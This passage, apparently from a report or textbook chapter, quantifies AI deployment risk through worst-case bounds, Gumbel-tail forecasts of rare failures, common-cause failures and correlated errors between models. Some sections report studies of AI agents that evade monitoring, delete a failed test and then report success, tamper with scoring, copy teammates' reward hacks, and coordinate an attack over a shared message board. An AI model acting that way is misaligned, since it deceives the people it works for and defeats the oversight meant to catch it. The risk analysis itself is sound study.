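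Writers of AI scenarios could start from material such as the Lloyd's Market Association's (2026) list of possible insurance claims from AI, which includes illness caused by an error in an AI-controlled drinking water system. Carpenter and colleagues want to collect loss estimates rather than set limits, but a regulator could compare the estimates with a developer's capital, as Lloyd's does with its syndicates.

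The worst case is then only the worst scenario on the list, and the list is bound to be incomplete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, but they doubt that anyone can list all the relevant events for advanced AI.

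Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit accept that AI disasters could be global and could trigger one another. But they argue that a cyberattack or a biological weapon would cause similar kinds of damage with or without AI, so insurers can reuse what they already know. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001. These are good reasons to run the exercise, but they don't show that the largest loss on the list is the largest possible.

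An insurer's worst case can also be much smaller than society's, since a policy limit caps the insurer's payout but not the harm. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports that the developer Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

### For and against worst-case reasoning

Worst-case reasoning makes most sense against people who are looking for the worst input. Suppose a model fails half the time on one prompt in a million and never fails on the rest. If users send prompts at random, the failure probability is 1 in 2 million. The model could therefore meet a strict limit on its average failure rate and still fail half the time for an attacker who has found the bad prompt, and for everyone the attacker shares it with.

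A worst-case bound also helps when nobody knows the probabilities. An operator may not know whether an agent will misuse a bank account once in 1,000 tasks or once in a billion, but can still find out how much money the agent can access.

The main objection to a worst-case rule is that it forbids too much. The file-management agent described earlier can archive a folder for 5 dollars or delete it for free, but deleting an only copy loses 1 million dollars. An agent that minimises its worst possible loss will archive every folder, even if the chance that a folder is the only copy is 1 in a trillion. At those odds, archiving a trillion folders would cost 5 trillion dollars and prevent an expected loss of 1 million dollars.

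Simeone's approach to limited data is a sensible compromise. The agent considers every distribution that is plausible given the data and chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. If the data show that the chance of deleting an only copy is at most 1 in a million, deleting has a worst-case expected loss of 1 dollar, and the agent deletes. If they show only that the chance is at most 1 in 100,000, the worst-case expected loss is 10 dollars, and the agent archives instead.

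The worst case can also fail to distinguish between options. A hospital considering an AI triage system faces the same worst outcome, a patient's death, whether or not it uses the system, so it has to compare how likely that outcome is under each option.

The other objection is that the result depends entirely on which events are included. Lloyd's asks syndicates for a "realistic" forecast of their maximum losses rather than an absolute maximum, and deciding what is realistic requires some view of how probable it is. Whoever writes the list treats the events on it as certain and all others as impossible.

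Both an average and a worst case leave out events that nobody listed, but adding a very unlikely event changes the average little and can greatly raise the worst case. Suppose an engineer discovers that System A, the shopping assistant, has a 1 in a trillion chance per query of causing a million-dollar loss. Its average loss rises by one ten-thousandth of a cent, but its worst case rises from 10 dollars to 1 million. If a payment server stopped every loss above 200 dollars, the discovery would raise the worst case to at most 200 dollars.

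## How does a failure rate per query become a risk for a whole deployment?

Suppose each query has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing a million-dollar loss. A service handling a million queries a day would suffer such a loss about once in 2,700 years, while one handling a billion a day would suffer one about every 1,000 days. The rate per query is the same for both, so anyone who wants to limit how often the loss happens has to consider the number of queries.

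### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

If each of n queries fails with probability p, then:

expected failures = np

This holds even if failures tend to occur together, because averages can always be added. The chance of at least one failure is simple to calculate only if the queries fail independently. Each query then succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, and:

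P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The chance of at least one harmful output is about 1% when np is 0.01, 9.5% when it is 0.1, 63% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Angell and colleagues use np as this chance, which is accurate only when np is well below 1. In their example of a million queries a day, each with a 1 in a million chance of a harmful output, np is 1, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

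System B, the agent that destroys a database once in 100 million queries, averages 0.01 failures a day at a million queries a day, or 3.65 a year. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 97%. To bring that chance down to 1%, its developer would have to reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 36 billion queries.

### Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task. If each of k steps fails independently with probability p, and one failed step spoils the task, then:

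P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 per step, a 200-step task fails about 2% of the time. If users start giving the agent 2,000-step tasks, 18% of those tasks fail, although the rate per step has not changed. To reduce the failure rate to 1% per task, the developer would need a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step for the shorter tasks and 1 in 200,000 for the longer ones.

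The formula overstates the risk if the agent notices its mistakes and corrects them in time. An agent that corrected nine out of ten mistakes would fail on about 2% of the 2,000-step tasks. A failure rate per task accounts for these corrections, so it is usually more informative than a rate per step.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, of 8,600 sessions of coding agents in real use, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. If a team ran 50 sessions a day at these rates, it would expect about one severe case of each kind daily. If each session had 100 steps, the same 2% would be about 1 in 5,000 per step, which sounds much safer even though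 the expected number of severe cases is the same.

### The definition of failure changes the forecast

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows a method from electronics, where engineers use heat or high voltage to make faults appear sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST) sends a model the same prompts many times, at several temperatures. Broadwater used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Four models each gave 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model judged the answers.

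To forecast incidents, APST multiplies the measured failure rate by the number of queries. The results for two of the models at temperature zero depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
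| Harmful answers, unclear refusals and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse than GPT-OSS under every definition, but GPT-OSS would meet a 5% cap under the first two and exceed it under the third. About 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish, which might annoy a user but would not help anyone commit a crime. Its failure rate under the broadest definition also varied with temperature, falling from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8.

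The forecasts apply to 100,000 queries like the 90 test prompts, not to ordinary queries. If 1% of a service's queries resembled the test prompts and the rest were harmless, the forecasts in the first row would fall to about 54 incidents for Gemma and 13 for GPT-OSS. The 1% is an assumption, and an operator would have to measure the real share.

Broadwater also compares APST with a shallow test that took three answers per prompt. The shallow test made the two models look almost equally safe, with safety scores of 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. The same scoring applied to the APST results would give about 0.88 and 0.92. Broadwater presents the contrast as a benefit of deeper sampling. Taking more answers to the same prompts does help to find those that fail only occasionally, but it does not change the expected average, so something else, perhaps a difference in grading, must explain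 much of the gap.

### Published rates and assumed volumes

Newer models have much lower failure rates on some tests. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one test, an agent freeing up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table converts four of these rates into risks for assumed numbers of runs.

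| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 10 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 8% | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 57% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Over 100 runs, three of the models are almost certain to cheat at least once, even though the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is nearly eight times that for Gemini 4 Neon. When systems are each likely to fail several times, the expected number of failures is therefore a better way to compare them than the chance of at least one. All these conversions assume that a company's tasks resemble Gray Swan's scenarios and that runs are independent.

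A developer can avoid the first assumption by measuring failure rates on its own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model and have a new model write the next response. A grading model counts the misbehaviour, and the researchers repeat the count on real traffic after release.

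Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. At an assumed 100 million responses a day, there would be 35,200 cases a day instead of the forecast 1,700. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were overall only about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

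*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses. If a deployment produced a billion responses a day, a misbehaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

### Some queries are far riskier than others

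A single failure rate also doesn't show how much the risk varies between queries. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, a person would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 25 attempts. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only 26% of them ever succeeded. Either most of them gave up after a few attempts or some people's prompts were far more effective than others'.

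Small changes in a request's wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning, then estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the most effective rewording. Someone who tested only the original would have thought the model almost perfectly safe on that subject.

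If users send random queries from a fixed mix, the average failure probability can replace p in the formulas, however much the queries differ. But a few rare queries may account for most of that average. The model described earlier, for example, fails half the time on one query in a million and never on the rest. At a million queries a day, it would fail once every two days on average. A test set of 1,000 random queries would have a 99.9% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and the tester would then measure a failure rate of zero even after sampling thousands of answers to each query.

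### Three measures of deployment risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. If 3 of every 1,000 answers to a query contain instructions for making a weapon, the query's elicitation probability is 0.3%. This probability measures how close a query comes to causing failures regularly, which can't be judged from whether the model failed in a single answer.

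Jones and colleagues define three measures for a deployment of n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n probabilities.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

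The measures can differ widely. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query exceeds a threshold of 50%, but the service averages ten failures and its aggregate risk is above 99.99%. If one query has an elicitation probability of 60% and the rest have zero, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 60%.

An operator worried about ordinary traffic should therefore look at aggregate risk. Worst-query risk matters more when an attacker can find the most effective query and send it repeatedly. The three measures extend a cap on the probability of failure to a whole deployment, but they cannot replace a limit on average loss or CVaR because none of them accounts for the size of the harm.

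### Forecasting from the ten riskiest test queries

To forecast all three measures, Jones and colleagues need to know how high the largest elicitation probabilities will be in a deployment much bigger than the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tester can estimate Q(100) directly, but not Q(100,000). The Gumbel-tail method extends the pattern in the riskiest test queries as follows:

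1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p, but it spreads out very small probabilities so that they are easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. The i-th highest of m scores has about i/(m + 1) of all queries at or above it.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
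5. Set S to 1/n, since the deployment has n queries, and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Under this line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the method assumes that it will keep falling by a third:

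| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Among a million queries, the riskiest one is expected to succeed once in every 15 tries, but a tester who saw only the first two rows might think the model is safe.

The forecast of Q(n) is also the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, the tester finds the number of queries at which Q reaches the threshold. If Q(1 million) is 50%, one query in a million has an elicitation probability of at least 50%. To forecast aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment, drawing most elicitation probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the fitted line.

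The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that becomes a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly because language models improve in a similarly regular way as developers train them on more data. Theory does not guarantee that a language model's scores belong to the Gumbel type, so experiments have to test whether it fits.

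### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained as assistants. They chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, they had another model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

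A typical forecast of deployment risk is useful, but some are badly wrong. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

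The researchers compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so ordinary queries influence the forecast as much as risky ones.

| Forecast for misuse | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in worst-query risk | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
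| Average error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method makes fewer of them, but 34% of its forecasts are still too low.

In most of these experiments, "failure" meant that the model gave one exact sentence. The probability of that sentence takes little compute to calculate, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose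 power-seeking or other misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were accurate too, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but that would mean extrapolating far beyond the range they checked. They also took the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask over time.

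### Later tests found forecasts that were too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots. They measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of worst-query risk was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

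The forecast error has three sources. Random noise in the test scores tends to make the forecast too high. The true tail may also curve away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, the deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of 10 billion prompts would include about 100 of them.

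The missing kinds of query probably explain some of the difference between the two sets of results. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries for a question from one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than those of real users. A low forecast is weak evidence of safety for varied traffic, because no statistical method can predict failures on a kind of query that is missing from its sample and has little in common with the rest.

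Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set, then train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But an early version of the training, without safeguards, made the forecasts more accurate while raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. A predictable failure rate can still be too high, so a regulator would need to limit the risk itself as well as the forecast error.

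Angell and colleagues improve a different part of the method. They use importance sampling to estimate the chance that a query gets any harmful answer, instead of the chance that it gets one fixed sentence. With estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst-query risk for the other 70%. This was an easier test than those above, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set. They also split the requests at random, so versions of the same request would usually have appeared in both sets. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests that better estimates for individual queries could improve the forecasts.

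### What each risk measure does as volume grows

An operator can calculate each risk measure for a whole deployment from a failure rate and a number of queries. The table shows the results for System A, the shopping assistant that loses 10 dollars on 1 query in 1,000, and for System B. Each system is assumed to handle a million queries a day, and their failures are independent.

| Period | Expected cost, A or B | Chance of a failure, A | Chance of a failure, B | 99% CVaR, A | 99% CVaR, B |
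|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 cent | 0.1% | 0.000001% | $1 | $1 |
| One day | $10,000 | Almost 100% | 1% | $10,800 | $1 million |
| One year | $3.65 million | Almost 100% | 97% | $3.67 million | $9.6 million |
| Ten years | $36.5 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | $36.6 million | $54 million |

Expected cost grows in proportion to the number of queries, so the ranking of two systems with equal traffic is the same over any period. The chance of at least one failure rises towards 100% for any system that can fail, and over ten years it is too close to 100% for both A and B to tell them apart.

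The gap in CVaR between the two systems grows and then shrinks as the period lengthens. They tie on a single query, B is about 90 times worse over a day, and it is only 1.5 times worse over ten years. The gap is largest over a day because B then has about a 1% chance of failing, which matches the worst 1% of outcomes that CVaR averages. Over longer periods, good and bad days offset each other, and CVaR moves closer to the expected cost. A regulator who wants CVaR to reflect rare disasters therefore has to choose the period and the tail level together.

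The worst possible total also grows in proportion to the number of queries, but it soon becomes too large to be useful. If every query in a day failed, A would lose 10 million dollars and B would lose 1 trillion. A daily cap on an agent's payments works better because extra queries that day cannot raise the maximum loss.

When losses are heavy-tailed with a tail exponent below 1, the typical total loss grows faster than the number of incidents. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many incidents make the typical total about 27 times as large, until losses approach the maximum a single incident can cause. While the total grows this way, CVaR does not settle towards a stable average over longer periods.

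When traffic doubles, a limit per query lets the expected number of failures double, while a fixed limit for the deployment requires the failure rate per query to halve. One argument for the per-query limit is that a service with twice the traffic also does about twice as much good. That is reasonable for mistaken refunds, which a company can repay, but much less convincing for a failure that could kill thousands of people, because the victims may gain nothing from the extra traffic. A limit on each deployment still does not cap the total risk across deployments. If ten independent services each have a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one in a year is 9.6%.

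## What changes when many copies of a model fail together?

The 9.6% yearly chance of a disaster among ten services holds if they fail independently. If all ten run on the same model and a single fault would bring them all down, the chance is 1%, but the disaster is ten times as large. The daily and yearly figures for Systems A and B also depend on assuming independent failures, which is often wrong for AI.

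### Why copies of a model fail together

Engineers call several failures with one origin a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the origin into a root cause, such as a design error, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. Their examples of coupling factors include shared design, software, procedures and environment. Copies of a language model can share all of these. They use the same weights (the numbers that training produces), often have the same system prompt, and depend on the same supplier for updates.

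Failures cluster when something changes for every copy of a model at once. A supplier might release a faulty update, or a news event might lead thousands of users to ask the same question on the same day. Sharing weights does not by itself make failures cluster. If a model always fails on 1 query in 100 million and its users send unrelated queries, the failures are scattered at random.

Attackers also reuse prompts that work. If 10,000 companies use the same agent and someone finds a prompt that takes control of it half the time, sending that prompt to all of them would compromise about 5,000. A second AI system that monitors the agent may miss the attack. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) warn in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that such an attack tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family too.

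### One shared defect under all four measures

In two hypothetical cases, System B handles a million queries in a day. In the first, each query independently has a 1 in 100 million chance of destroying a million-dollar database. In the second, a shared defect has a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing that day, and if it does, every query destroys a database.

| Measure, per day | Independent failures | Shared defect |
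|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of any failure | 1% | 0.000001% |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | $1 million | $1 million |
| CVaR at α = 0.999999 | $2.2 million | $10 billion |
| Worst case | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

The two versions have the same expected loss because the shared defect is a million times less likely than a single failure somewhere in the first version, but does a million times as much damage. A cap on the chance of any failure therefore strongly favours the version with the shared defect. If a regulator set that cap at 1 in a million per day, the second version would pass and the first would fail.

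This preference is built into the cap. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that when failures are associated, a precise form of positive dependence, the chance of at least one failure is never higher than under independence. The chance that all of them happen together is never lower than under independence.

CVaR at α = 0.999999 is the average loss over the worst one in a million days. If failures are independent, about 50 days in a million have at least two failures, and 0.17 have at least three. The worst one in a million days therefore have three failures 17% of the time and two the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 2.2 million dollars. The shared defect occurs on only 1% of the days in the same tail, but it costs 1 trillion dollars, so the average loss is 10 billion.

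At α = 0.99, CVaR is the same for both versions, because the worst 1% of days includes every failure in each. It equals 100 times the expected loss. The worst case is also the same for both, although a million independent failures in one day would practically never happen.

Any per-query limit gives the same result for both versions, whichever risk measure it uses, because any single query has the same chance of the same loss in both. To control common-cause failures, a regulator has to set the limit for a day, a deployment or all users of a model. Even if only 1% of System B's failures came from the shared defect and the other 99% were independent, its daily CVaR at α = 0.999999 would rise from $2.2 million to about $102 million.

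Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon believes the insurance industry could handle a single 400-million-dollar loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers can offset losses from a Florida hurricane with a quiet year in Japan, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many countries and industries at once, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

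### The beta factor

Developers often put several checks between a model's mistake and any harm, and common causes can defeat all of them together. Reliability engineers estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If two checks each miss a harmful output with probability p, then:

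P(both miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared misses, and the second covers independent misses that coincide. If each check misses 1 harmful output in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss 1 in a million. If 10% of the misses are shared, the first term alone is 1 in 10,000, so both checks miss about 100 times as often as they would if all misses were independent. Adding a third check with the same weakness hardly helps, because under this model a common cause defeats every check. Reducing the shared fraction, β, to 5% would nearly halve the joint miss rate.

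Rausand and Lundteigen describe how engineers choose β under IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic control systems. Engineers answer a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, diversity and training, and the scores give a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units and between 1% and 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Critics find some of the questions ambiguous and the scores arbitrary.

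Nuclear regulators have failure records to work from. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 1.1% of failure events in pairs of motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. The figure is 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or high temperatures. New data are becoming scarcer as plants become safer. American plants had about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

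For AI checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a much higher figure. They start from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. The effective number of votes from n judges whose errors have correlation ρ is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two effective votes from nine judges imply a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, this correlation corresponds to a β of up to 46%. At a β of 46%, two checks that each miss 1 in 1,000 faults would both miss about 1 in 2,200. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison indicative because the judges scored answers rather than auditing a system. The comparison is still a good reason not to use the much lower β values that engineers use for hardware.

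The beta factor also shows that a long list of safeguards can add little protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten that each have a 10% chance. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent and 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. At a β of 10%, it is about 1 in 100, so the ten techniques do no better than the single technique. Dung and Mai also analyze seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques' weaknesses are shared.

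The mechanism that combines the checks can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three agents that decide by majority vote and includes a separate term for this failure, which adding more agents does not reduce.

### Different models make some of the same mistakes

Using different models for different checks should lower β, but probably by less than one would hope. Software engineers had already learned this from programs written independently by people. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program without discussing it, then ran one million tests on each program. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures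 were independent, and on some tests eight failed together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs by different agents in different programming languages often failed on exactly the same tests. Many made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

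Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting therefore removed most isolated failures, but the worst groups still failed on nearly all of the 429 tests where failures coincided.

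*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guesses would agree 33% of the time. In a dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guesses do. The percentages also do not measure how often both models are wrong, so they do not give a value for β.

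Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers, so an operator who picks the two best models may get less diverse errors than one who picks two mediocre ones. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. An AI judge can therefore understate a failure rate.

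Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the employers made their decisions independently.

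### Agents that copy each other's failures

Agents that read each other's work can also pass failures to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

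| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Detecting the cheating therefore did not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread from 11% to 30% of agents over a few rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

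Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The rates may be very different in other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Some definitions of common-cause failure exclude cascades like this one, in which one failure triggers the next. The distinction matters for a limit because the shared defect in System B made failures coincide without changing the average, while copying also raises the average. A team of 16 agents would produce about one cheat at the 7% rate of agents working alone and about 15 at the 94% rate. If testers measure agents one at a time, even a limit on expected cost, which normally does not depend on independence, will be based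 on the wrong rate.

Outside such experiments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a security incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack through a shared message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. It is therefore unclear how much of the attack came from the agents influencing each other and how much from a tendency to cheat that they already shared.

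### Staged release

A developer can reduce the damage from a faulty update by releasing it in stages. Suppose an update would introduce System B's shared defect, and the developer first sends only 1% of the day's queries to the new version. If those 10,000 queries all destroy databases, the developer withdraws the update, and the loss is 10 billion dollars rather than 1 trillion. The expected loss falls from 10,000 dollars to 100, and CVaR at α = 0.999999 falls from 10 billion dollars to 100 million. A first stage of ten queries would limit the loss to 10 million dollars.

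But the chance of any failure is still 1 in 100 million, so a developer who only has to meet a probability cap gets no credit for staging.

Staged rollout works best against faults that are frequent and show up quickly. A first stage of 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of producing at least one failure if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but only a 1% chance if the rate is 1 in a million. A defect that stays dormant until a certain date would go undetected in every stage that ended before then.

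Delay can also cost more than it saves. If the update closes a security hole that is costing 50,000 dollars a day, holding it back from 99% of queries costs about 49,500 dollars a day. Staging reduces the expected loss from the defect by only 9,900 dollars. A developer minimising expected cost would therefore release this update to everyone at once, while one following a strict CVaR limit would stage it. The developer could instead disable the vulnerable feature while testing the update, though the service would be less useful in the meantime.

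### More than one supplier

An operator could also split its traffic between two suppliers. Suppose each supplier's model handles half of System B's queries and has its own 1 in 100 million chance of a shared defect. Either defect would now cost 500 billion dollars. As in the earlier split-traffic example, the expected loss stays the same but the chance of any failure rises.

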